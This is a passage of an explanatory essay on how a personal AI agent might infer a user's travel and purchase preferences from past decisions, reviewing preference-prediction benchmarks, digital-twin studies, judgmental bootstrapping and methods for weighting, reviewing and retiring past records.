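A personal memory can hold statements as well as choices, and agents seem to use statements more easily. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 models with downloadable weights on simulated bookings and purchases. In one variation, the memory contained an outdated note, such as one saying that the user wanted the cheapest flight and didn't need a nonstop, and a newer note with the current requirement. Agents broke the current requirement in 21 percent of runs with the outdated note and 19 percent without it, a difference that could be chance.

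The agents were worse at handling an unsettled preference. When a note said that the user hadn't decided and wanted to be asked before booking, they asked only 46 percent of the time.

Agents also have trouble with preferences that apply only in some situations. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues on ignored proposals, the user sometimes accepted a proposal only for certain situations, so the agent had to act in those and ask in others. The best combination of model and memory got both right in 43 percent of pairs, and most did much worse. An agent would need the same skill to follow an endorsement such as "book me a nonstop like last time, but only on short trips."

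Choices without any explanation are harder still for models to use. *HABIT-Bench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) contains histories for 114 invented users, with hundreds of sessions about food, money, software and travel. They include one-off exceptions, habits that changed, and suggestions that the user never accepted. Models had to pick which of four actions fitted the user's habits.

Random guessing would score 25 percent, and the best of eight memory systems averaged 33.6 percent across the four subjects. With the same model, a condensed version of the whole history scored 42 percent. The best memory system with that model reached 54.6 percent on travel but only 25.4 percent on software, where questions combined several habits that changed often.

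The models still made many mistakes when the researchers gave them the relevant evidence, so poor search was only part of the difficulty. Human reviewers who saw that evidence agreed on the answer from 93 percent of the time for travel to 100 percent for finance. The two models tested were not the strongest available in late 2026, and better ones may close some of the gap. But the users' habits were designed to have a definite answer, which makes the task cleaner than reading a real inbox.

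### Adapting the swap test to a personal log

These experiments give good reason to expect that retrieved purchases will influence an agent, especially on close calls and near-identical cases. They don't show how much influence is desirable. In a refund case, the policy determines the correct decision, so a label that contradicts it is an error. Mara's agent has no such policy, so it should give weight to what she bought, but less to a booking that an employer's cap explains.

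None of these experiments tested whether a model makes that adjustment when given a real person's log, and none compared an agent's choices with what the person wanted after thinking it over.

A researcher could test the adjustment fairly easily by adapting the swaps that Yao and colleagues used. The agent would see Mara's new trip many times without booking A, with booking A, and with booking A plus a note about the cap. Suppose it picks the nonstop in 60 percent of runs without A and 40 percent with it. If adding the note raises that only to 45 percent, three-quarters of A's influence remains, and the agent is still treating her employer's limit largely as her own taste. A fourth version, with A's fares but no purchase, would show whether the prices alone affected the choice.

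This test needs no answer key, so a company could run it on volunteers' libraries before letting an agent spend their money. The company would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the underlying model, since the effects in the refund experiment varied widely even within the Claude and GPT families.

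## How well a person's history predicts their choices

A swap test would show how much a past booking changes an agent's choice, but not whether the change helps the agent choose for Mara. Researchers usually check this by testing how well a model predicts choices they have hidden from it. The score means little without a baseline. If 80 percent of travellers take the cheaper flight, an agent that always picks it will be right 80 percent of the time without knowing anything about the individual traveller.

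### Bets on a prediction market

On a prediction market, people buy and sell shares that pay out if a particular event happens. *BehaviorBench* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used public records to reconstruct the trades of 2,000 accounts on the market Polymarket. Models predicted which outcome an account would end up backing and whether its next trade would be a purchase or a sale. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate of eleven models on both tasks.

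| What GPT-5.4 saw | Final position | Next trade |
|---|---|---|
| The wallet's recent history | 70.8% | 75.4% |
| A written profile based on the wallet's history | 73.2% | 69.1% |
| Similar records from other wallets | 71.0% | 68.9% |
| No history (one figure for all models) | 53.1% | 52.9% |

A summary profile worked best for final positions, which depend on fairly stable tendencies. The next trade depends more on what the wallet has just done, which the summary leaves out. Longer histories kept improving predictions of trades, while a modest amount of history gave most of the benefit for final positions.

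The third row shows the study's retrieval condition, in which the software searched a separate pool of 11,676 wallets that excluded the target wallet. For final positions, other people's records helped about as much as the wallet's own recent history. Some of the 18-point gain from recent history may therefore come from learning how people generally bet on such events. None of the conditions searched a wallet's own past for similar decisions, which is what Mara's agent would do.

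Yang and colleagues also warn that a wallet isn't necessarily one person, since someone may control several and a program may run others. They excluded trades after December 2025 because volume then rose sharply, plausibly as more software began trading. Even the human traders made many similar bets in quick succession, which gives a model much more evidence than four flights would.

### A month or so of daily life

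The data in JARVIS-Bench is closer to what a personal agent would see. In *Benchmarking Personal Intelligence Agents on Long-Horizon Real-User Daily Traces*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 42 people log their meals, work, shopping, travel and sleep for 28 to 44 days. The participants also answered 100 four-option questions about their preferences, and the researchers tested how well 54 models could predict the answers.

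The best model, GPT-6 Astra, got 35.0 percent right with no information about the person. Random guessing would get 25 percent, and the model presumably did better because some answers are more common than others. It got 51.2 percent with the first 14 days of the log, 55.0 percent with the whole log, and 58.9 percent with a written profile of the person as well. It scored highest, 73.2 percent, when it also had a summary that another model had written from the person's answers to the same survey. The summary was vague and named no question or option. An agent with only an inbox wouldn't have such a summary.

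Even the 55.0 percent probably overstates how much predictive information real logs contain. About half the events in each log are synthetic. The researchers had GPT-5-mini write them to fill gaps, using the summary of the survey answers and planting clues such as a late dinner or a reordered errand. The tested models were therefore partly decoding clues that another model had left. However, participants confirmed that a sample of the synthetic events seemed plausible for their lives.

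The researchers repeated the test on four models with the synthetic events removed.

| Model | No log | Real events only | Real and synthetic events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 34.7% | 38.1% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 36.0% | 38.6% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.8% | 38.7% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.2% | 30.8% | 32.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the synthetic events make the evidence denser but don't create it. The table supports a less favourable reading, because real events alone raised the three stronger models' scores by only 3 to 5 points compared with no log, while a log that included synthetic events raised them by 11 to 14. The weakest model did worse with the real log than with no log. Removing the synthetic events also roughly halved the log, so a complete record of a real month might help more. GPT-6 Astra wasn't among the four models.

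The study also attributes more of the improvement to behaviour than to profiles. Averaged over all 54 models, the log raised accuracy from 34.8 to 47.2 percent, and the profile added another 3.5 points. But the study never tested the profile without the log. A profile alone might have provided much of the same information, in which case adding the log would have made little difference.

Mara has booked few flights, so it would be useful if records from other areas of her life could help predict her travel choices. The researchers tested this with three GPT-5 models by removing one area of life from the log at a time. Removing leisure events lowered accuracy on leisure questions by 12.8 points, the largest drop. Removing travel events lowered accuracy on travel questions by only 5.0 points, even though travel events alone had raised it by more than ten. Records from other areas seem to have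 made up some of the difference. But the same survey summary shaped the synthetic events in every area, which could have created this overlap between areas. Questions that combined several areas were the hardest, and GPT-6 Astra got only 67.1 percent right even with the summary.

### Picking the item a shopper bought

*APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could predict a shopper's final choice between similar products. It used 5,648 shopping sessions from a video platform that also sells goods. Each shopper had searched at least twice, looked at ten or more items or videos, and bought something within half an hour. The model was given a search, records from the shopper's previous 60 days, and the products the shopper had viewed, about 14 on average. It had to pick the one they bought, which a random guess would get right about 7 percent of the time.

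GPT-5.2 picked the right product 23.8 percent of the time without any history and 25.6 percent with 60 past records when it was given the shopper's first, vague search, such as "campus ootd" (outfit of the day). With the more specific search made just before the purchase, history raised its score from 33.4 to 37.4 percent. It did best, at 43.3 percent, as an agent that could look up more of the history and product details.

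The histories contained more information than the language models used. UniSAR, a specialised model that the researchers trained on shoppers' past searches and orders, improved from 14.1 to 25.9 percent on the vague searches when it had the person's history. The language models scored higher without the history because they understood the searches better, but they improved much less when given it.

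When the researchers replaced the viewed products with random ones, GPT-5.2 scored 95.9 percent because it could eliminate most of the alternatives that didn't match the search. A high score on this test shows that a model can match products to a request, but not that it can predict a particular shopper's preferences. Mara's agent has the harder version of this task because both of her flights go to the right city on the right day.

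Modecrua, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026), of the software company Amity, report much higher scores in *Large Behavior Model*. They trained a language model on the purchases of 1,500 customers of a retailer, then tested how well it predicted whether customers would buy a product, leave a decoy product, add a particular item to a basket or respond to a promotion. The best version of the model averaged 88.7 percent across the four tasks, compared with 80.1 percent for GPT-5.5.

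The decoys were products the customer hadn't bought and may never have considered. APeB avoids this problem by using only products the customer had viewed, but it acknowledges that search rankings and stock also affect what people buy.

The Amity study also found that accuracy depended heavily on the evidence given to the model. On a harder version of the purchase questions, the study's specialised model did little better than chance without any evidence about the customer. It reached about 60 percent with the names of similar items, and 95.9 percent with one line that spelled out the similarity. GPT-5.5 scored 73.4 percent with that line. Most of the improvement over chance can therefore come from software that compares a product with past purchases before the language model makes a choice. GPT-5.5 did better than the specialised model at telling a customer's real shopping trip from a fake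 one, scoring 81.2 percent against 68.9.

### Digital twins and the typical person

In this research, a *digital twin* is a language model that uses information about a person to answer questions as that person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, finances, reasoning and other topics. They then invited the same people to 19 new studies and compared the participants' responses with the twins' on 164 measures, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job.

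They scored accuracy as one minus the average error divided by the length of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, predicting 6 for someone who answers 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. They also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none.

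| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The person's answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The detailed answers improved the correlation but barely changed the accuracy. Suppose, for example, that a nonstop is worth $100 extra to Mara and $140 to her colleague. A generic model predicts $120 for both, while a personalised model predicts $80 for Mara and $120 for her colleague. Both models are off by $20 for each traveller, but only the personalised one correctly predicts that the colleague values nonstops more. An agent using the personalised model would still wrongly reject a nonstop for Mara at an extra $90, while one using the generic model would buy it.

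Most of the twins' answers stayed too close to what the model would have said anyway. They varied less than the people's answers on 154 of the 164 measures. Changing the underlying model didn't solve this, and the best variant tested had a correlation of only 0.232. A newer paper, *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026), reorganised the survey answers into a profile of each person's background, way of deciding and way of evaluating options. Across 100 people and 17 tasks, two small GPT-5.4 models did about 1.2 to 1.3 percentage points better with these profiles than with the raw answers.

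A model can also have a low average error because most people are fairly typical. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues gave language models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models complete a 60-question personality test as each person. GPT-4's predictions of openness, on a scale from 1 to 5, were off by an average of 0.50, compared with 0.68 for random draws from the scores of a large population. The posts therefore seem to have helped GPT-4 predict openness.

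But two smaller models, Gemma and Llama, were off by only 0.47 without being given any posts. The typical person in this group was very open, with a median score of 4.25, so a model could do well by predicting high openness for everyone. GPT-4's error also varied widely between people, from about 0.2 for the most open quarter to 1.1 for the least open quarter. These are old models, but the same check would be useful for new ones. An agent's average score across all its users would be a poor measure of how it treats those with unusual tastes, who have the most to gain from a personal agent.

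### When copying a mistake counts as correct

Suppose a researcher hides Mara's booking C and asks two agents to predict it. One picks the one-stop because she often takes the cheapest flight late at night. The other picks the nonstop because the short connection is risky and the nonstop costs only $60 more. Mara booked the one-stop, so the researcher scores the first agent as correct, even if she would have preferred the nonstop on reflection.

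BehaviorBench, APeB and the Amity study all score models against what people did. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the limit of this approach for their market data, which they don't present as a measure of anyone's rationality. The limit is another form of the inversion problem.

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose Mara chooses between two flights 100 times and, on reflection, would stand by 80 of her choices and change the other 20.

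| | Matches on the 80 choices she stands by | Matches on the 20 she would reverse | Score against what she bought | Score against what she would want on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 76 | 14 | 90 | 82 |
| Agent 2 | 74 | 4 | 78 | 90 |

There are only two flights each time, so an agent that departs from one of the 20 purchases she would reverse picks the flight she would want. Agent 2 serves her better even though agent 1 predicts her purchases better. Any agent that scores above 80 against her purchases must repeat some of her mistakes.

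Peng and colleagues found that digital twins knew facts their human counterparts didn't and were more likely to give the answer that standard theories of rationality recommend. Unlike people, the twins also didn't follow a default option in a new experiment. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) similarly found that twins behaved more like *Homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory, than like human decision-makers.

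These differences lower a twin's score as a predictor, but some could be useful in an agent. Mara would presumably like her agent to use the correct baggage fees even if she doesn't know them. Still, a model can avoid human errors without having learned what a person wants. Some of the differences were also matters of opinion rather than error, such as the twins being more accepting than their human counterparts of algorithms that screen job applicants. The twins did follow the default in a classic experiment, probably because the underlying model was trained on the experiment's results.

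### Scoring against what people say

Some tests score models against people's statements instead. JARVIS-Bench uses survey answers. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) describes a twin that uses a person's profile and up to seven of their earlier ratings to predict how they will rate a new message. Statements avoid some of the problems with purchases, which can depend on an employer's spending cap or on whether the buyer can be awake at 1 a.m.

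People don't always do what they say. *Words or Deeds?* (2026) cites experiments in which people broke about a quarter of their promises, and others in which they broke more than half of their agreements to cooperate with language-model agents. A mismatch between what someone said and what they did doesn't show which is closer to what they would want on reflection.

Survey answers also vary from one occasion to another. In an earlier test, the twins that Peng and colleagues used were 72 percent accurate. That was 88 percent of the accuracy people achieved when they answered the same questions again, which puts people's own accuracy at about 82 percent. JARVIS-Bench uses the participant's answers as a ceiling of 100 percent, but a participant who retook the survey a month later would probably answer some questions differently. A repeat survey would show how much of the gap between 55 and 100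 percent an agent could realistically close.

Responses can also be scored without the person's input. *LUNAR* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic app histories for 150 users and had a language model grade responses against a list of relevant facts from each history. This measures whether a response uses the evidence, but the users are fictional, so they can't be asked whether they would have wanted it used that way.

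### A test of reflective judgment

These tests measure prediction, or agreement with a quick statement. To test whether an agent decides as a person would on reflection, researchers could have volunteers reconsider a sample of their own decisions under better conditions:

1. The researchers choose decisions from each volunteer's log, such as flights, hotels and subscriptions, and reconstruct the options.
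2. They add information the volunteer may have lacked, such as arrival times and the chance of missing a connection.
3. The volunteer chooses again while rested and without a time limit. The researchers don't remind them what they bought or how it turned out.
4. The volunteer repeats the exercise two weeks later. If the two answers differ, the researchers record that the person has no settled preference.
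5. The agent gets the same descriptions and the log up to the original decision, and either chooses or asks.

The most informative cases are those where the volunteer's settled answer differs from the original purchase, because an agent that copies the log would get all of them wrong. When the volunteer has no settled preference, the agent could reasonably ask, or choose either option if the stakes are low.

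The researchers would also need to run the same model without the log. The model might avoid short connections for everyone, and so correct Mara's mistake in booking C without having learned anything about her. If the log improves the model's predictions of her purchases but not its agreement with her settled answers, the model has learned her habits without getting better at deciding for her. A third run with a different volunteer's log would show whether any improvement depends on the person's own history.

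Volunteers won't be perfect judges of their own decisions. Mara would remember missing her connection, and might now avoid any layover because of that one experience. The researchers could reduce this problem by including new choices that resemble the old ones. People may also choose the healthy or thrifty option when nothing is at stake, so the researchers could give each volunteer one of the things they picked. If someone's tastes have changed since the original purchase, a different answer doesn't mean the purchase was a mistake, so the researchers would have to ask about this directly.

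The test would also take much more effort than hiding a purchase. At two minutes per decision, 40 decisions in two rounds would take each volunteer 160 minutes. If people reversed one purchase in five, each volunteer would provide only eight of the most informative cases. Testing a few hundred volunteers could show which of two agents is better on average, but Mara couldn't judge from eight cases how far to trust her own agent.

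## Weighting, correcting and retiring past decisions

An agent doesn't have to wait for such a test before it treats some records more cautiously than others. The simplest method is to give each record a *reliability weight* between 0 and 1, which expresses how far the agent trusts that choice as evidence of what the person wants. The similarity-weighted vote then becomes

*V*(*a*) = Σ *w*(*q*) *s*(*p*, *q*), summed over the past cases *q* in which the person chose *a*

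Here *w*(*q*) is the weight of the past case, and *s*(*p*, *q*) is its similarity to the new decision, as before. Mara's agent might use these weights:

| Booking | Mara bought | Similarity | Weight | Reason for the weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One-stop | 0.9 | 0.2 | Her employer's cap ruled out the nonstop | 0.18 |
| B | Nonstop | 0.7 | 1 | No known problem | 0.70 |
| C | One-stop | 0.8 | 0.2 | She booked at 1 a.m. and regretted it | 0.16 |
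| D | Nonstop | 0.6 | 0.5 | The ticket was for her mother | 0.30 |

Without weights, the one-stop won by 1.7 to 1.3. With them, the nonstop wins by 1.00 to 0.34.

Suppose the agent asks Mara about booking A, and she says she would have taken the one-stop even without the cap. The weight of A rises to 1 and its contribution to 0.90, so the one-stop now leads by 1.06 to 1.00. This one answer, which the agent could not have found in her log, reverses the recommendation.

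The weights are guesses, however, and there is no evidence that a booking made under a spending cap should count exactly a fifth as much as an ordinary one. Beshears and colleagues support the general idea, since they recommend giving more weight to choices by people who are experienced or confident. In one study they cite, people who chose index funds with low fees were more confident in their choice than people who chose expensive ones. That supports asking Mara how sure she was about a booking, but it doesn't show how to convert her answer into a weight.

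A past decision's weight also depends on the new decision. Booking A should get a low weight for a holiday and a high one for Mara's next work trip under the same cap. The agent should set its weights by a rule before it counts the votes, because adjusting them afterwards can make either flight win.

Low weights also leave the agent with less evidence. The four weights add up to 1.9, equivalent to about two bookings, and B alone provides most of the weight for the nonstop.

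### Averaging many choices

Weights help only when the agent has a reason to doubt a particular record. Many mistakes leave no sign in the record, but random ones can cancel out over many choices. Psychologists have studied a version of this called *judgmental bootstrapping*, in which they build a simple formula that imitates an expert's judgments and use it in place of the expert.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested the method on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had used scores from a personality questionnaire to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula that took a weighted sum of a patient's 11 scores, with the weights chosen to match that psychologist's ratings as closely as possible. He did not use the patients' actual diagnoses to fit the formulas.

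The formulas nevertheless predicted the diagnoses slightly better than the psychologists they imitated. The average correlation with the diagnosis was 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the psychologists, and 86 percent of the formulas beat their psychologist. When Goldberg built the formulas from only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72 percent still beat their psychologist.

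A formula that copies a person's judgments can be more accurate than the person because people are inconsistent. A bored or tired psychologist may rate the same scores differently on different days. The formula combines the scores in the psychologist's usual way but always gives the same answer for the same scores. A formula that copied Mara's decisions would likewise remove this day-to-day variation, called occasion noise.

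It would not remove a mistake that she makes every time. If psychologists generally give too much weight to a misleading score, formulas based on their ratings will too. A formula that Goldberg derived from actual diagnoses reached a correlation of 0.44, which suggests that consistency fixed only a small part of what the psychologists got wrong.

Later work raised doubts about how much of the expert's judgment these formulas capture. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes describes how he and Bernard Corrigan replaced the fitted numbers with random ones, keeping only the direction of each effect, so that better grades, for example, always counted in an applicant's favour. They tried 10,000 random formulas for each of several prediction tasks.

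One task was to predict how professors would later rate graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with the later ratings, though only 23 of the 111 students had comparable scores. Formulas based on the committee averaged 0.25, random formulas averaged 0.39, and a formula that gave every fact equal weight reached 0.48. The committee's knowledge of which facts mattered was useful, but equal and even random weights predicted better than the committee's.

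To choose flights for Mara, an agent needs to know how much she cares about each factor, as well as which factors she cares about. Dawes notes that different weights produce similar rankings as long as options that do well on one factor don't tend to do badly on another. Students with good grades often have good test scores too, so an applicant who does well under one formula tends to do well under another. But cheap flights tend to be inconvenient, so their ranking depends on how much weight Mara gives to price and convenience.

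A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose two travellers score flights on cheapness and convenience, measured on comparable scales. One counts cheapness double and the other counts convenience double. If the correlation between cheapness and convenience is *r*, the correlation between the two travellers' scores is

(4 + 5*r*) / (5 + 4*r*)

When *r* is 0, this equals 0.8, so the travellers mostly agree. When *r* is −0.8, it equals 0, and one traveller's scores don't help predict the other's. An agent choosing flights therefore needs to know how Mara balances cost against convenience, which Dawes's random formulas did without.

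Estimating that balance takes a lot of data. According to Dawes, fitted weights may need 15 to 20 observations for every fact in the formula before they beat equal weights on new cases. For a formula with price, travel time and arrival time, that would be 45 to 60 flights, and Mara has booked four. Averaging is better suited to groceries or meeting invitations, where a log may hold hundreds of separate decisions.

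The wider evidence supports a modest benefit from using formulas based on people's judgments in place of the judgments themselves. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined results from 259 task settings in 78 papers. The judgments had an average correlation of 0.55 with the right answers, compared with 0.64 for the formulas. The formulas had a larger advantage when the people were inconsistent or inexperienced. Karelaia and Hogarth caution that a proper test of a formula requires new cases, which their comparison doesn't use.

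Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, left out studies in which people received feedback on their accuracy, because real decision-makers rarely get any. Formulas did better than people in 42 of the remaining 52 tasks, with an average gain in correlation of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 over novices and 0.03 over experts, and the gain over experts could be due to chance. If Mara counts as an expert on her own tastes, a formula may add very little.

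These studies also had an outcome to predict, such as a diagnosis or a student's grades. They show that consistency brings people's judgments closer to the facts, but they didn't test whether it brings a shopper's choices closer to what the shopper would want on reflection.

### Modelling the errors

An agent can correct for an error that always pushes in the same direction if it knows how the error works. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built software that tries to infer a person's preferences, false beliefs and lack of self-control together. They tested it on imaginary people walking to lunch through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop.

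In one example, a walker takes the shortest route to a café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. A walker who had wanted doughnuts all along could have gone to the shop's other branch, which was closer. A better explanation is that the walker planned to eat at the café and gave in to temptation.

The software represents temptation with *hyperbolic discounting*, which can produce the same reversal as in the gym example, where the man plans to go but stays at home on the day. It multiplies the value of anything *d* steps in the future by

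1 / (1 + *kd*)

The number *k* sets how impatient the person is. Evans and colleagues call people *naive* if they don't foresee that they will change their minds and *sophisticated* if they do. A sophisticated walker might take a longer route to the café to avoid the doughnut shop.

The software considers many possible walkers, each with their own tastes, beliefs, impatience and tendency to act at random. It calculates how likely each of them would be to take the observed route, and uses Bayes' rule to update their probabilities:

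P(walker | route) ∝ P(route | walker) × P(walker)

The last term is the *prior*, the probability the software gives to each kind of walker before it sees the route.

In the most relevant experiment, a walker ate doughnuts on two occasions and went to the café once. Counting choices alone would suggest that this person prefers doughnuts. The software gave a 59 percent probability that they preferred the café, partly because they had taken a detour to reach it. When Evans and colleagues showed the same three routes to 50 people, 54 percent thought the walker preferred the café. The reported margin of error was seven points, so opinion may have been evenly split.

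The software matched people's explanations more clearly in another experiment, in which 71 people saw one of two routes and wrote down why the walker might have taken it. For each route, the three most plausible kinds of explanation were the same for the software and the participants. These included false beliefs, such as not knowing that the noodle shop was closed.

These results show that the software interprets behaviour roughly as an onlooker would. They can't show that its conclusions are correct, because the walkers were imaginary and had no real preferences to check them against. Evans and colleagues say that future work needs more realistic settings and a better standard than onlookers' opinions.

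Someone also has to tell the software which errors are possible and how common they are. Suppose Mara's agent starts by assuming that avoiding a stop is equally likely to be worth $40 or $150 to her, and that when she chooses carefully, she picks the flight that suits her 95 percent of the time. In booking C, she gave up the nonstop to save $60. The table shows what the agent should conclude if it also assumes that, at 1 a.m., she sometimes takes the cheapest flight regardless of her preference.

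| Assumed chance that she just took the cheapest flight | Probability that avoiding a stop is worth only $40 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 10% | 87% |
| 50% | 65% |

The booking is the same in every row, so the agent can't tell from bookings alone which row is right, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies. The research on decision fatigue gives little support for a figure as high as 50 percent, and an agent that assumed one that high could dismiss choices that Mara meant.

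### Six ways to learn what people want

The agent can also look for better evidence than an ordinary purchase. Beshears and colleagues describe six ways to learn what people want without assuming that their choices always show it. They had economic policy in mind, but each method has a counterpart in a personal library.

| Approach | What Mara's agent could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Structural estimation | Model her tastes and her errors together | Goes wrong if the model of her errors is wrong |
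| Active decisions | Have her choose with no option preselected | She may still choose in a hurry |
| Asymptotic choice | Give more weight to choices she made after gaining experience | She may get little practice at rare decisions |
| Aggregated revealed preferences | Start from what most travellers choose | Hides differences between people |
| Self-reported preferences | Ask what she wants and how sure she is | People don't always do what they say |
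| Informed preferences | Favour choices made with good information or expert advice | The adviser may be selling something |

Evans's lunch software is an example of structural estimation. This approach also requires deciding which parts of a person's behaviour to respect. An economist might accept someone's attitude to risk but treat their impatience as a mistake.

Self-reports can show a conflict that an agent would miss if it saw only receipts, such as a smoker's wish to quit. Beshears and colleagues cite figures from around 2000 in which 70 percent of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41 percent had stopped for at least a day in the previous year while trying to quit.

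People can also state their preferences when they aren't buying anything. Beshears and colleagues suggest asking a diner four hours before a meal how many courses they plan to eat. Mara's log can only show what she paid when she was booking, so her agent could similarly ask her on a Sunday how much she would pay to avoid a layover.

Better information may not change people's decisions much. In one experiment, researchers gave employees a two-page survey that explained how their employer would add money to their retirement savings. Reading it didn't lead employees outside the plan to join, even though some were turning down what amounted to free money. If Mara's agent shows her the risk of missing a connection and she ignores it, she may not mind the risk, or she may not have taken it in.

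Beshears and colleagues don't consider any of the six ideal, and recommend combining them. They would have governments offer advice only when several approaches agree, and leave people free to ignore it. An agent could adopt a similar rule for choices that Mara has left open. It can act within the permissions she has given it if her experienced choices and her statements agree, and should ask her if they conflict.

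### Letting the principal review the records

Mara can also correct the library herself. She can endorse booking B by saying, "Do this again whenever the cheap flight lands after midnight." She can distinguish A by saying that it applies only to work trips, or overrule C by calling it a mistake. The agent should keep overruled records and mark them as such, so that it doesn't later find the same confirmation email and add the booking to the library again.

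These corrections are valuable, but each is a judgment Mara makes at a particular time and in response to a particular question. Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018), in *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!*, point out that asking people what they want influences their answers. People may answer differently when a choice is described as a loss instead of a gain, or when they are asked at another time. Mara could answer "Was it worth $80 to arrive before midnight?" differently from "Would you land after midnight to save $80?"

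People can even endorse choices they never made. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the researchers used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had turned down, then asked them to explain their choice. People missed most of the swaps, and many gave reasons for preferring the face they hadn't picked. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

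Findings about faces may not apply to flights, and Mara may remember a trip well. Still, if her agent wrongly recorded that she picked her mother's nonstop flight, she might confirm the record and supply a convincing reason. The agent should show her the original email and ask who chose the flight before it suggests an answer. It should also label her explanation as given later and store it separately from any reason she gave at the time.

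Knowing the result of a decision can distort a review too, which is called *outcome bias*. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described to people a doctor's decision to perform a heart operation with a known risk of death. People rated the decision as better when the patient survived than when the patient died, although the odds were the same in both versions. If Mara had made her connection in booking C, she might now remember the booking as a clever way to save $60.

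The missed connection still matters, though, because Mara may not have known the odds. Suppose she thought the risk of missing it was equally likely to be 5 or 30 percent. After one missed connection, the probability that the risk was 30 percent rises to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.05), or about 86 percent, so she would be right to become more wary of that connection. But if she then learned that the risk was only 5 percent, the miss would not show that she had chosen badly.

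The agent could ask separately whether she would make the same choice again with the information she had then, and whether she would make it with what she knows now. The first answer helps the agent judge the old decision, and the second is more useful for the next one.

Regret is also a weak guide because someone who regrets a decision might have regretted the alternative even more. Lyngs and colleagues wrote a fictional debate among technology executives about what their product should try to achieve, in which one character raises this objection to another's proposal to minimise users' regret. Mara can't compare her two flight options from experience because she took only one of them.

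### When to ask

Reviewing every record would take too long. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 decisions would take Mara more than eight hours, and many of her answers would be useless because no future decision would depend on them.

A question about an old record is worth asking only if a plausible answer could change what the agent does, now or later. The agent can check this for the current decision by recalculating the vote for each plausible answer before asking. Each row below changes one thing in the weighted vote from the start of this section.

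| What Mara might say | One-stop | Nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| No answer yet | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| A: she would have taken the one-stop without the cap | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| A: she would have taken the nonstop without the cap | 0.16 | 1.90 |
| B: the late arrival was her only reason | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| C: she stands by the choice | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| D: her mother chose the flight | 0.34 | 0.70 |

If the late arrival was the only reason for B, the agent sets that booking aside, because the new one-stop lands in the afternoon. If Mara would have taken the nonstop in A, the agent counts her answer in favor of the nonstop.

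Only an answer about A or B can change the winner on its own, so the agent shouldn't bother Mara with questions about C or D today. But some of the resulting leads are tiny and rest on rough weights. If C had a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.2, Mara's first possible answer about A would leave the nonstop ahead by 1.00 to 0.98. When the result is that close, the agent should show her both flights.

A question that could change the winner must also be worth interrupting Mara for, as in the earlier comparison of a toothpaste order with a flight. That comparison treats each question separately, but people get tired of interruptions. If the agent asks ten worthwhile questions in an evening, Mara may start tapping "yes" without reading. The agent could save questions that aren't urgent for a short monthly review, and avoid asking for lasting endorsements at 1 a.m. If she does give one at that hour,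 the agent can follow it for the current booking and check later whether she wants to keep it.

### Expiry and life changes

An agent also needs a way to stop some records from influencing its decisions. Experiments by Xiong and colleagues showed that agents do better when they store only good examples. The researchers also tested rules for deleting old records. One removed records the agent had rarely retrieved recently. Another removed records it had used several times with poor results.

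When the health-records agent stored only records that passed a strict comparison with the correct answers, deleting rarely used ones cut its memory from 1,012 records to 302. Its accuracy hardly changed, at 39.0 percent compared with 38.9 percent without deletion. Deleting records with poor results raised accuracy to 42.7 percent. Some of those records resembled the new task but had not helped the agent reach a similar answer.

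When a language model judged the results under the second rule, the accuracy of the agent that identified network attacks fell from 60.7 to 53.1 percent, probably because the judge's mistakes led the agent to remove useful examples. Mara's agent has no set of correct flights to compare against, so it should be slow to delete a booking from its log when it thinks the trip went badly.

Deleting rarely used records can also remove useful precedents from a personal library. Mara buys toothpaste far more often than she moves house, but her last move could be a valuable precedent for the next one. It is better to *retire* a doubtful record, which means keeping it but no longer using it as a precedent. If storage isn't a problem, the agent doesn't need to delete the record, though Mara should always be able to do so for privacy.

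Past decisions go out of date at different rates. The supermarket studies suggest that grocery preferences can stay fairly stable for a year or two, but a new baby could make last month's travel bookings a poor guide. Instead of giving every record the same expiry date, the agent could link each one to the conditions that made it relevant. Booking A, for example, applies to work trips for as long as Mara has the same employer and the same cap.

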